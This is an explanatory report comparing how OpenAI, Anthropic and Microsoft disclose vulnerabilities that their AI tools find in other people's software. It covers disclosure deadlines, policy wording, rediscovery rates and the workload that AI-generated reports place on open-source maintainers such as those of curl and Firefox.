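# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclose the software vulnerabilities their AI finds

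## What is outbound disclosure, and how did AI developers present their first finds?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not, such as running the attacker's code or revealing another user's data. People who find vulnerabilities often cannot fix them, because the code belongs to another company or to an open-source project. Anyone may read and reuse an open-source project's code, but a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, look after it and decide which changes to accept. An outsider who finds a vulnerability therefore has to decide whom to tell first and when to make it public.

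Outbound disclosure is how a company handles the flaws it finds in other people's software, as opposed to the reports it receives about its own. Companies that build AI models now regularly have to decide what to do with such flaws, because their models have become good at finding them. Microsoft, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) each announced such finds between March 2025 and February 2026.

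### From private report to publication

Most finders practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish later, usually once a fix exists. The finder first sends a technical description to the project's security contact, preferably with a proof of concept (code or steps that trigger the flaw). The maintainer then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. If the maintainer accepts the report, they write and test a patch, sometimes with the finder's help, and release it with an advisory, a short public notice describing the flaw. The advisory normally has a public identifier, either a CVE number from the CVE programme or a GHSA number from the code-hosting site GitHub, and often a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale. The full technical details follow immediately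 or some weeks later.

*GRUB CVE disclosures* (Setje-Eilers, 2025) is a typical advisory. Posted to a public security mailing list in February 2025, it announced 21 CVEs in GRUB2, a bootloader that starts many Linux computers, with a paragraph of explanation and a score for each. The fixes became public at the same time.

Nothing in this sequence makes a maintainer hurry. For over a decade, Google's researchers let the vendor choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, was dissatisfied because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Delay mattered mainly because of rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else, who may be an attacker. Project Zero had growing evidence that this was happening, so it gave every vendor a disclosure window of 90 days, stated in the first message.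 If the vendor had not fixed the flaw by then, the team published it anyway.

Vendors did not like this. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reported that in January 2015 Google Project Zero published an unpatched Microsoft flaw for the second time, and did the same to Apple within two weeks. In response to the objection that publishing unpatched flaws helps attackers, Project Zero argues that a typical report covers only one of several flaws an attacker must chain together, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could find a similar flaw unaided. This argument depends on attacks being difficult to build, which is less true now than it was in 2019. Such cases are also rare. By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4.5%) without an available patch.

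Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline to the whole company. It justified the number by pointing to other organisations' deadlines rather than by a calculation, and called it "middle-of-the-road". The coordination centre CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, 120. Google did have data showing that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the more recent ones, though both figures leave out bugs that were still unfixed. It added a 14-day grace period for patches with a firm release date and invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word.

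In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch before it published a bug's details. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a bug fixed on day 47 and published on day 77. Willis (2025) announced a trial, starting in July 2025, in which the team would also disclose that it had filed a report within about a week of doing so, without the technical details. Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial.

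That model has since changed because of AI. On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced 90+30 with a flat 90 days from report to publication, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days protected nobody. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in targets that had once yielded a few a year. Vendors asked for a gradual change because they feared that an abrupt cut would force them to fix bugs with deadlines before more serious ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline.

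### Microsoft and the bootloaders

A bootloader is the small program that runs after a computer's firmware and loads its operating system. Whoever controls it can control everything that starts afterwards. Secure Boot is meant to prevent this by checking the digital signatures of boot code before it runs. Bootloaders are still attractive targets because they run without the memory protections of a modern operating system. The bootloader GRUB2 is also written in C, which leaves memory safety largely to the programmer, and it contains code for reading many file systems and image formats.

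In March 2025 Microsoft announced that its researchers had found 20 vulnerabilities in bootloaders with the help of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams. Eleven were in GRUB2 and nine were in U-Boot and Barebox, two bootloaders common in embedded devices.

The researchers began by asking Copilot which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain flaws. It suggested networking, file systems and cryptographic signatures, and they chose file systems. They gave it the code for one file system, JFFS2, and asked for every potential security issue, then for the five most pressing. They checked the five by hand and found three false positives, one unexploitable flaw and one real integer overflow. Copilot next searched for the same pattern elsewhere in GRUB2, and then for similar code on GitHub. The GitHub search mostly returned copies of GRUB2 until the researchers narrowed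 it. It led them to U-Boot and Barebox, which share code with GRUB2.

Most of the flaws were simple. In the code for the JFS file system, for example, GRUB2 reads the length of a link from the disk, adds one, and reserves that much memory. An attacker who supplies the disk can set the length to the largest number that 64 bits can hold. Adding one then wraps the result to zero, so GRUB2 reserves no memory and the attacker's data overwrites adjacent memory.

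Microsoft stressed efficiency, estimating that Security Copilot had saved about a week of manual review, but did not explain how it reached that figure. It also did not say which of the 20 flaws Copilot had found, and the team had also used conventional code analysis, manual reading and fuzzing (feeding a program masses of random input until something breaks). The announcement is therefore decent evidence that the tool helped, but weak evidence of how much. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* treated the announcement partly as a way to win customers for the product, and noted that Google had credited Big Sleep with finding a flaw in the database engine SQLite the year before.

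The disclosure mostly followed standard practice. Microsoft notified the maintainers of all three projects, and Red Hat helped it inform manufacturers. The GRUB2 maintainers released fixes on 18 February 2025 and the other two projects did so on 19 February, weeks before Microsoft's announcement.

Microsoft also said that it had worked with the GRUB2 maintainers to contribute fixes. In the maintainers' announcement, *GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, Kiper (2025) credited nine of the release's 21 CVEs to Jonathan Bar Or, the Microsoft researcher who signed the company's post. B Horn also found one of the nine, a small example of rediscovery. Of the 73 patches, Bar Or wrote one, Horn 31 and Lidong Chen of Oracle 23. Authorship is a rough measure, and Kiper thanked Bar Or among those who had prepared patches, but other people plainly did most of the repair work.

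Two of Microsoft's eleven GRUB2 flaws do not appear in that release under the numbers Microsoft gave. One, an overflow in the code for the HFS file system, closely resembles a flaw that Kiper credited to Horn under a different number. The other is a weakness in how GRUB2 compares cryptographic values. This flaw, at least, was published before it was fixed. A maintainer had discussed a plan to deal with it in December 2024, but the bug report was still open on 2 May 2025, when Amin (2025), in *Bug#1102217*, asked for news on behalf of Debian users.

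The published severity scores are below the critical range, which starts at 9.0, although SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Using AI to Uncover Critical Bootloader Vulnerabilities* called all 20 flaws critical. Kiper scored Bar Or's nine between 4.4 and 6.4, in the medium range, assuming the attacker already had high privileges on the machine. SC Media reported the highest score in the press, 7.8, which counts as high. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56737* rated the HFS flaw moderate because an attacker would have to trick someone into running GRUB2 with a specially made disk image.

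The security writer Bruce Schneier gave a more accurate assessment in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security. "Nothing major here," he wrote, because the flaws were not exploitable out of the box, though he was still impressed that an AI tool had found them. In a comment below the post, Adam Shostack, who has written on threat modelling, asked about the false-positive rate and noted that the JFFS2 test implied 80%, counting the unexploitable flaw as a false positive. Five candidates from one file system are too few to give a reliable rate, but all five had to be checked by a person, and Microsoft's staff did this before any maintainer saw a report.

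### OpenAI's Aardvark

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, published in October 2025, focused more on a product than on any particular flaw. Aardvark was an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools. It ran on the model GPT-5 and was open to selected partners in a private beta.

Aardvark works in four stages. It first reads a whole code repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect and how its design protects it. It then checks commits, the individual changes to the code, against that model, including past commits when a repository is first connected. If it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm. Finally, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, which Aardvark scans and attaches to the finding for a person to review. The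 sandbox test matters most for disclosure, because a flaw that the agent has triggered takes a maintainer much less work to triage than one it only suspects.

OpenAI reported that Aardvark identified 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories, which contained known flaws and others that testers had planted. This figure measures recall, the share of existing flaws that a tool finds, and doesn't account for false alarms. A tool that flagged every line of code would score 100% but be useless to maintainers. Known and planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, and OpenAI did not say how many repositories or flaws the test covered.

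The open-source results were stronger evidence, though there was less of it. OpenAI said it had found and responsibly disclosed "numerous" vulnerabilities, ten of which had received CVE identifiers. A CVE identifier shows that a flaw is on the public record but indicates little about how serious it is. OpenAI did not name the projects at that point. It stressed collaboration, offered free scanning to some non-commercial projects, and described its disclosure policy as "developer-friendly", without rigid deadlines.

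On 6 March 2026 Aardvark became Codex Security and opened to ChatGPT's business customers. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported that false positives had fallen by more than 50% during the beta, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. These figures are hard to use without a starting rate, because a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 10% to 5% both halve the rate but would matter very differently to a maintainer. OpenAI emphasized false alarms evidently because maintainers had told it that they already received too many low-quality reports.

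The CVE count had risen to fourteen, "with dual reporting on two", apparently meaning that someone else had also reported those two flaws. OpenAI's list of examples contains sixteen identifiers, perhaps because the two were in addition to the fourteen. This time OpenAI named projects, including the encryption library GnuTLS and the code-hosting software GOGS, so that outsiders could look up the flaws. In the same announcement, it also reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 1.2 million commits over 30 days. Those findings came from beta participants who had connected their own repositories to the tool, so they measure the product's use rather than outbound disclosures.

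### Anthropic's five hundred

Anthropic had reported AI-found bugs to open-source projects before 2026. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes general programming errors in popular Python packages such as NumPy. The first large claim about security flaws came on 5 February 2026, with the release of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had "found and validated" more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old.

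Anthropic gave Claude a virtual machine with current versions of open-source projects, along with ordinary debuggers and fuzzers, and no special instructions on how to use them. The researchers looked mainly for memory corruption, the same family of errors as Microsoft's overflows, because a machine can confirm that such errors exist. They usually crash the program or set off a standard checking tool. A crash doesn't prove that a flaw is severe, so Claude critiqued and ranked the crashes and removed duplicates. Anthropic's security researchers then validated each remaining flaw and wrote the first patches by hand. As the number of flaws grew, the company brought in outside researchers. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also reported that humans validated every flaw.

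The post described three flaws that maintainers had already patched, and these examples show what was new more clearly than the total does. In GhostScript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, fuzzing and a first reading of the code failed to find a flaw. Claude then read the project's history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a smart-card utility, Claude searched for calls to a C function notorious for joining pieces of text without checking their length, and found an overflow in a line that fuzzers rarely reached.

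The third case, in the image library CGIF, required understanding the compression method itself. CGIF set aside memory on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns and inserts an extra "clear" symbol when the table fills up. Claude forced this to happen, which made the output larger than the input and overflowed the memory. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests that ran every line and branch of the library could still miss the bug.

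The figure of 500 counts flaws that Anthropic had validated but had only begun to report. Anthropic assigned the severity label itself and published no scores. Its post named three of the affected projects but left out how many candidates the company had rejected during validation, which is the number a maintainer would most like to know. Some readers took the post for an advertisement. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), replied that the vulnerability researchers he talked to did not think it was a joke.

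Better support came a month later, when *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. That is far fewer than 500, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix the flaws, rated their severity itself and classed 14 as high.

Anthropic urged defenders to secure as much code as possible before attackers had the same abilities. Carlini and colleagues also warned that 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up" against the speed and volume at which language models find flaws. Nine months later, Anthropic cut its main window to 30 days.

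## When will each developer make a vulnerability public?

OpenAI sets no deadline for making a vulnerability public. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced the company's rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, left its timelines "open-ended by default". Anthropic sets deadlines in days, with a list of exceptions. Microsoft's published terms, which date from 2011, have no deadline.

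### OpenAI's six circumstances

The current text, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), carries the date 22 September 2025. OpenAI states there that it does "not commit to strict publication timelines". It reports flaws privately first and usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer explicitly agrees. It may also publish in other situations, which makes six circumstances in all:

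- The vendor or maintainer has given permission.
- Credible evidence shows that attackers are already using the flaw.
- Contacting the vendor may be futile, for instance because nobody answers.
- The vendor is unlikely to act, or has not shown "appropriate diligence" since hearing of the flaw.
- OpenAI considers publication essential to protect itself, its users, other people or the public interest.
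- The law requires publication.

OpenAI decides for itself whether most of these circumstances apply. It does not define diligence or say how long it must go without a reply before it considers contact futile. Even when a circumstance applies, OpenAI says only that it may publish. A maintainer therefore can't tell from the list the earliest or latest date a flaw could become public.

OpenAI may also publish if "timelines shift" or if it materially disagrees with the maintainer about severity or patching. It reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether and says that nobody may rely on it.

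OpenAI may also report a flaw privately to outside bodies without the maintainer's consent, in "certain circumstances" that it does not list. These bodies include CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) in the United States or abroad. OpenAI may do this "in addition to, or instead of" informing the maintainer, so an agency could learn of an unpatched flaw before the maintainer does.

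OpenAI announced open-ended disclosure timelines in June 2025, and the August wording of its policy already said that it did not commit to strict ones. In October, CyberScoop's *OpenAI releases 'Aardvark' security and patching model* mistakenly attributed this change to the September revision.

OpenAI gave itself more discretion over disclosure in September. The August version of its policy listed three circumstances for making a vulnerability public: permission, active exploitation, and protection of OpenAI, its users or the public interest. It treated a maintainer's silence as a possible exception. The September version moved silence into the main list, added lack of diligence and legal duty, and widened the clause on protection to cover other people and property. OpenAI also added a right to inform agencies without consent and a warning against relying on the policy. The text still carried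 its September date in July 2026, and there is no sign of a revision since.

Maintainers who take part in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme run with the security firm Trail of Bits, "remain in control" of how disclosure is handled. The first participants included cURL, Python and the Go project. OpenAI's general policy still applies to all other projects.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

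Anthropic announced its new disclosure timelines on 16 November 2026, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*. Whether the old or new timelines apply to a vulnerability depends on when it was reported to the maintainer.

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported on or after 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
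| Publication of all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |

The changeover is abrupt. A serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December 2026 has a deadline of 31 March 2027, but one reported a day later has a deadline of 31 January.

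All of these deadlines are targets that Anthropic "aims" to meet unless it finds a compelling security reason not to, according to its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who is making progress on a fix may ask for 14 more days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic may also adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", such as an unusually complex fix, and says it will explain its reasons.

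Some fixes cannot be finished in 30 or 45 days. Anthropic gives two examples in its announcement: fixes for software that is difficult to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, and fixes for flaws in a technical specification that many programs follow. In such cases, it promises to agree on a timeline with the vendor. When the same pattern of error affects many projects, it aims to notify every maintainer before it publishes.

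Every flaw used to have a 90-day deadline, but the deadline now depends on severity. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium rather than high could gain 15 days, and Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer's rating unless it has credible evidence of attacks. OpenAI's position is nearly the opposite, since a disagreement about severity can itself be a reason for it to publish.

Anthropic does not apply the new deadlines to findings that no human has reviewed, a growing class of reports that includes those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say what deadline applies to those findings.

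### What Anthropic publishes after a patch

Anthropic says it will share details after 30 or 45 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first". It also says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details. The previous policy had the same two sentences with different numbers. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, thought those sentences contradicted each other.

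They are compatible if Anthropic means to publish twice, first a short notice when the patch comes out, naming the project and the type of flaw, and then a full account 30 days later. If the maintainer patched on day 10, the notice would come out around then and the full account on day 40. Anthropic probably means this, since it says the wait gives users time to install the fix.

Anthropic's website doesn't separate the two stages, though. *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure window closes, and then links to a page that normally includes a file with the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If the window closes when the patch appears, that file comes out 30 days early. If it closes 30 days later, Anthropic shares little during the 30 days "after a patch is released".

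The wait also applies only to software that has a patch. If the deadline arrives first, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withhold the technical details. When a maintainer patches on day 29, users get another month before the full account appears, but if the maintainer misses day 30, users may get no extra time. This gives maintainers an incentive to finish on time, as Google's old 90+30 rule did.

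The month's wait may be of little use. Google had abandoned its own 30-day wait as ineffective three days before Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic's own research also casts doubt on the practice. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours rather than weeks. An attacker with a comparable model needs only the patch, so the wait mainly holds back attackers without such a model.

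### Microsoft's terms from 2011

Microsoft wrote its rules for disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds long before its bootloader work with Security Copilot. Microsoft's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure from philosophy to practice* (April 2011) announced a public document on coordinated disclosure and an internal policy for employees who find flaws in third-party products. A team called Microsoft Vulnerability Research (MSVR) handles the reports.

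Microsoft's public document (Microsoft, 2011) sets no deadline. It says that MSVR will periodically ask the vendor for progress and a "best estimate" of when a fix will be ready. MSVR will then publish an advisory with or after the vendor's own, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The document also states that "Under no circumstances will Microsoft release details of an unpatched vulnerability", but it makes an exception if there is evidence of public attacks.

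Microsoft lists three situations in which it may issue an advisory before a fix exists: the details are already public, attackers are using the flaw, or the vendor fails to respond. Its explanation of the third is odd, because it will call a vendor unresponsive only as a last resort, and even then it describes issuing an advisory only if the details leak or attacks begin. On that reading, a vendor could keep a flaw private indefinitely by not answering. Microsoft also allows itself "slight deviation" from the process in unusual cases.

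These remain the most specific terms Microsoft has published. Microsoft's current page on MSVR refers to "accepted" disclosure practices, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* repeats the principle that a fix comes before details unless attacks are under way. Neither page has a deadline or a separate rule for flaws that AI finds. In April, Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) predicted that AI would uncover many more flaws and described new automation for checking them, but it set no terms for flaws in other people's software. In June, Microsoft (2026) linked its AI scanner, codenamed MDASH, to coordinated disclosure through controls on who can see the findings, but gave no timeline.

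Microsoft's 2011 document is not a reliable guide to everything the group does, because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has different disclosure practices. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) advised people who report flaws to set a deadline and called 90 days the industry standard. In its documentation, GitHub accepts publication if maintainers don't respond or ask for too long a delay. GitHub's Security Lab, which has its own disclosure policy, also uses AI to find flaws in open-source projects and checks them by hand before reporting them, as GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes.

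The parent company, Microsoft, still opposes uncoordinated disclosure, at least for its own products. In 2026 someone published code for attacking unpatched Windows flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* quoted Microsoft calling this "never justifiable". Microsoft is a very large software vendor as well as a finder of vulnerabilities, so it has an obvious interest in a norm under which nobody publishes first.

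### A silent maintainer

Suppose a developer's AI finds a high-severity flaw in an open-source library, the developer reports it on 10 January 2027, and the maintainer never answers.

Anthropic would aim to pass the case to an outside coordinator on 25 January and publish on 9 February. Under its old rules, it would have gone to the coordinator on 9 February and published on 10 April. The coordinator now has 15 days, instead of 60, to find someone who can fix the flaw, which is probably the rule change's harshest effect on neglected projects. If the maintainer responded in early February with a fix under way, Anthropic could extend the deadline to 23 February.

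OpenAI sets no deadline for making a flaw public. It could publish if its attempts to notify the maintainer proved futile, if the maintainer had not acted with appropriate diligence, or if attacks began. If the library were widely used, OpenAI could also publish in the public interest. In the meantime, it could tell CISA or a CERT. It could also keep the flaw private for a year without breaking any commitment.

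Going by its 2011 document, Microsoft would look for other ways to reach the maintainer. If the library had no known security address, Microsoft would first send an introductory email, then send the report only after someone agreed to receive it. It would not publish the details unless attacks began. The same flaw could become public after a month, whenever OpenAI chose, or possibly never, depending on whose model found it.

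### Is rediscovery rising?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that when one model can find a flaw, another is "increasingly likely" to find it too. If so, keeping the flaw secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

Maintainers have reported the same trend. In April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on the oss-security mailing list that everyone should treat flaws found by language models as already public. Red Hat engineer Lang (2026) supported this from experience in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writing that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while Red Hat was still keeping them private. A few weeks later, under the same title, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, the file-sharing software, were reported more than once.

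That is one developer's rough estimate for one well-known project. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, and no indication of how far apart the reports came. Obscure projects that fewer people scan presumably have less duplication. But attackers don't send reports, so counting duplicates misses their rediscoveries, which matter most.

Bagnall added that invalid reports seemed to be "invalid in their own ways". An experiment in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* fits this pattern. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran 300 repeated scans of the same JavaScript code to test whether AI reviewers would report the same problems each time. The models consistently found the flaws on the benchmark's reference list, but their additional reports varied heavily between runs. Real, findable flaws may therefore be the ones that several people's models agree on, although a flaw on a benchmark list could be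 easier to find than one that has gone unnoticed for twenty years.

Other developers also have models that can find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

There are known cases of different parties finding the same flaw. Garrity described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the firm AISLE had found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic reported it. OpenAI says that two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found, and five of the six registered Firefox entries withdrew. Several contestants may have been relying on that flaw, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and the patch may have broken their attacks in some other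 way.

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings does not measure how often other people find the same flaws, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) misread a rise from 2 to 1,670 duplicates between September and November 2026 as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic does note on the page for each published finding when somebody else already knew of the flaw, but its dashboard includes such flaws in the total of valid findings without counting them separately (Anthropic, 2026). It could evidently publish a rediscovery rate, which would make its case for the new deadline much easier to judge.

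Even a high rediscovery rate would not determine how long a developer should wait before publishing. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders rediscover a third of flaws within 90 days, at a steady pace. They would then rediscover about 13% within 30 days (1 minus the cube root of two thirds). A maintainer who fixes a flaw by day 30 instead of day 90 avoids a good deal of risk. But if the flaw is still unfixed on day 30, Anthropic's publication reveals it to every attacker, and in 87% of cases nobody else had found it. Rediscovery is therefore a reason to fix flaws sooner, but it justifies publishing them sooner only if publishing speeds up the fix or users can protect themselves without one, for example by switching off the affected feature.

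Anthropic's answer is that models now help write fixes too. They do, but two weeks before announcing the new deadlines, Anthropic wrote on its dashboard that "patches take a long time to create". Writing the code is also only part of the job. Bagnall noted that some organisations have engineers who do little but plan upgrades, while other software updates itself unnoticed, and he doubted that every project should follow the same process. He also thought that language models made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, because the models make it easier to build an attack from a patch.

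Attackers do not yet seem to favour the flaws that AI finds. CyberScoop reported Garrity's count of 1,061 such vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. This is mildly reassuring about the danger of the flaws, but it is little help in judging how long they would have stayed secret.

### What moves a slow vendor?

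OpenAI made the same forecast as Anthropic but drew the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 it said it expected its models to find more bugs of increasing complexity, and argued that these "may require deeper collaboration and more time". By October it had also objected that strict timelines can "pressure developers", CyberScoop reported.

Some flaws are too complex to fix quickly, but that is a better argument for extensions than for having no deadline. Anthropic makes an exception for changes to a specification, which it accepts can't be finished in 30 days, but an ordinary missing length check doesn't need one.

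The better argument against disclosure deadlines is that they put pressure on maintainers, an objection vendors had also raised with Google. A maintainer with forty reports, each with its own deadline, has reason to work through them in order of deadline rather than severity.

But deadlines are meant to put pressure on vendors. Google adopted them because vendors were too slow without them. OpenAI can instead persuade vendors by helping with the patch, informing an agency, or publishing if it decides the vendor lacks diligence. Good vendors may not need any of this. OpenAI says that three of the flaws it found in Chrome's JavaScript engine were fixed within days of entering the code. But a vendor inclined to ignore reports has no date to plan around and can't know how long OpenAI will wait.

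Even a fixed deadline leaves the publication date uncertain if the finder doesn't keep to it, and Anthropic has had to give another 30 days to serious reports that were already past their 90-day deadline. GitHub's documentation advises even reporters without a strict policy to give maintainers a clear idea of when they intend to publish. OpenAI could do this for each report and still keep its timelines flexible, but its policy contains no such promise.

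## What do the developers promise the people who must fix the bugs?

A deadline limits how long a maintainer has to deal with a report. The number of reports that arrive at once and the work each one takes matter just as much.

On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, got an email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic scanning service they had recently joined. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the work that followed. Stenberg, who founded curl, used some scripting and "lots of manual fiddling" to turn the reports into separate entries in the project's issue tracker, and spaced them over several days to spare the team. The maintainers judged each report, confirming five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classing 36 reports as ordinary bugs. Three reports described no bug. Another had the problem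 backwards, and the change it suggested would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

Stenberg found the reports far too long, even for simple bugs. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. Stenberg still thought the reports were of high quality, but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

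In 2025 maintainers complained instead that AI reports were mostly wrong. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Better reports don't necessarily mean less work, because a maintainer can close a report once they find it is false, while a true one requires a fix, a test and a release.

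Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, drew the same conclusion from its own bug-hunting. In *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the firm says finding bugs is now the easy part, and the harder work is confirming them, rating them correctly and writing patches that a maintainer will accept.

### What the policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules about what they send to maintainers. Microsoft has published none specifically for flaws that AI finds, although it helped with the GRUB2 fixes.

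| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before sending | A security engineer reviews every AI finding | A human researcher has "generally" confirmed the finding |
| Proof of concept | Typically included, "where possible" | No commitment |
| Suggested patch | No commitment | Included when its tools produce one, with a label showing its origin |
| Labelling of AI finds | A credit to "Aardvark" | A clear label on the report |
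| Channel | Usually the project's own procedure; avoids public trackers | Private notice, with no channel specified |
| Bug bounties | Generally does not take part | No commitment |
| Pace | No commitment | Tries to agree on a pace before sending large volumes |
| Severity | May publish if it materially disagrees | Generally defers to the maintainer |

OpenAI makes a firmer promise than Anthropic to review findings. Six outside security firms do much of the checking for Anthropic, but Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that it sends other findings directly to maintainers without the same independent check, and that these may include false positives. Some maintainers ask for them, though the dashboard's wording implies that others receive them without asking.

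Under its policy, OpenAI offers maintainers a proof of concept and aids such as a Docker image, a packaged environment in which they can reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's policy is instead to offer to work with them to make its candidate patch fit for release. The proof of concept would probably save maintainers more time than help with a patch. Arapov said that an engineer can verify a report right away if it comes with a working exploit, while most of the patches curl received needed further work. In practice, both companies go beyond their policies. OpenAI designed Aardvark to attach a patch to its findings, and Anthropic's reports to curl included code to reproduce the bugs.

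Only Anthropic makes a promise about the volume of its reports. Its policy says it will try to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large volume of findings, except for flaws already under attack. The policy doesn't define a large volume or commit Anthropic to reaching an agreement. Anthropic put this more strongly in November, when it conceded that shorter deadlines might increase the pressure on maintainers and said it would "continue to agree on a sustainable pace" before sending many findings.

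Anthropic's promise to pace its reports matters more under the new deadlines, because forty serious reports sent on one day would all fall due a month later. Pacing prevents this, but it means Anthropic holds known flaws unreported while others could still find them. OpenAI lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles and sets no limit on volume, so it could also send forty reports at once, but it would not attach deadlines to them.

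Maintainers have a good claim to the last word on severity, because it depends on what their software is supposed to protect against. Outsiders often misjudge it. Trail of Bits found that models rated everything as critical unless they had explicit guidance. Anthropic's scanner rated one of the curl findings medium and the rest low, and the maintainers downgraded the medium one.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it generally avoids bug bounties, in which a project pays for valid reports. One effect is that its models don't use up money that a project has set aside for human researchers.

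### Mozilla asks for everything

Human review protects maintainers from bad reports, but it also delays good ones. In early 2026 Mozilla chose to do without human review. Ben Asher and colleagues explain how Mozilla came to that decision.

The Anthropic team first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced many, but some might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to find new ones. They began with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from untrusted websites. After twenty minutes Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. One researcher confirmed the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of Firefox, and then two colleagues confirmed it too. The team sent Mozilla a description of the bug and a patch that Claude had written and the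 team had checked. By that time Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic while it was still sorting through these crashes. After a technical discussion and a few more hand-checked reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even if some crashes had nothing to do with security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. These yielded 22 vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says is more than Firefox received from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148.

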